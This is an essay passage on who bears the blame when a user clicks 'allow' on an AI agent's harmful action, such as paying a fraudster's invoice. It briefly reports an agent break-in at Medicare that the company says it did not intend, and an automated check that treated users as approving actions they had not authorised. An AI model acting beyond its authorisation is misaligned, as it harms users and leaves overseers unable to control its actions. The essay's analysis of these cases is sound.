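OpenAI said in its statement on the Medicare breach, quoted by Cyprus Mail, that its models "took actions we did not intend". The company was running the agent itself, so it could not point to a customer who had approved the break-in. But most agents have a user who might have clicked "allow", and that click can be used as evidence against her.

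The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology.

A serious objection to relying on disclosure and approval is that adding information to a prompt may do more to protect the developer than to improve the owner's decision. If the owner approves a prompt that shows only "Pay the supplier's invoice, $4,800", she can reasonably say that nobody told her the money was going to a new account. If the prompt mentions the account in its sixth line, the developer can point to that line and to the saved image of the prompt. The developer may also know that most people in a controlled test approved a clearly dangerous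 command, so it can foresee that many users will miss the line.

The best argument for leaving some decisions to users is that they know what they intended, and nobody else can be sure of it. Software can guess their intentions wrongly, as when Anthropic's automated check treated users as having agreed to actions they had not authorised. If users made none of the decisions, the developer or the bank would have to guess what they wanted.

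That reply justifies asking her what she wants, but not making her responsible for facts she could not know. She may not know whether the assistant read the earlier invoices, how often it copies false bank details, or whether the bank can recall a payment. Her approval is good evidence that she wanted to pay the supplier, but much weaker evidence that she accepted a risk nobody had explained.

The owner's share of the blame should also depend on how the developer presents the warning. If she gets one prompt that week, reads "new account, not confirmed" at the top and approves without calling, she deserves much of the blame. If the same words appear on each of 200 prompts, including those for familiar accounts, she deserves much less. Otherwise, developers could avoid responsibility by putting a warning on every prompt.

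Who bears the losses also affects what developers build. Suppose an assistant's customers make 10,000 first payments to new accounts in a year, 1% are fraudulent, and each fraud costs $4,800. The customers would lose $480,000 if they approved every payment. A rule that held each payment until someone called the supplier would cost them $50,000 in time, at $5 a call, and prevent most of the losses if the calls were reliable. A developer that bears none of the losses has little financial reason to build the rule, apart from protecting its reputation and keeping its customers.

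The law leaves largely open who must compensate whom after a user approves a harmful action. Articles 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act do not settle the question. The GDPR gives a right to compensation only for breaches of data protection, so it does not cover every bad payment. Under the FCA's position, a regulated firm cannot shift its duties to a supplier, but this does not by itself get the owner her $4,800 back. English case law on invoice fraud is also of little help to her.

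The owner would need a claim against the thief, the bank or the developer to recover her money, and her contracts with the bank and the developer may matter a great deal. If the bank's terms treat any payment made through her login as her instruction, the bank may not need to rely on her click. The click could matter more in a dispute with the developer, and she would want a record of whether the prompt mentioned the new account.

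A larger company would usually bear the loss itself, but the clerk who approved the payment might lose her job. Investigators should also ask why the finance department let the assistant pay new accounts after a single click, and whether anyone had told the clerk to confirm such accounts by telephone.
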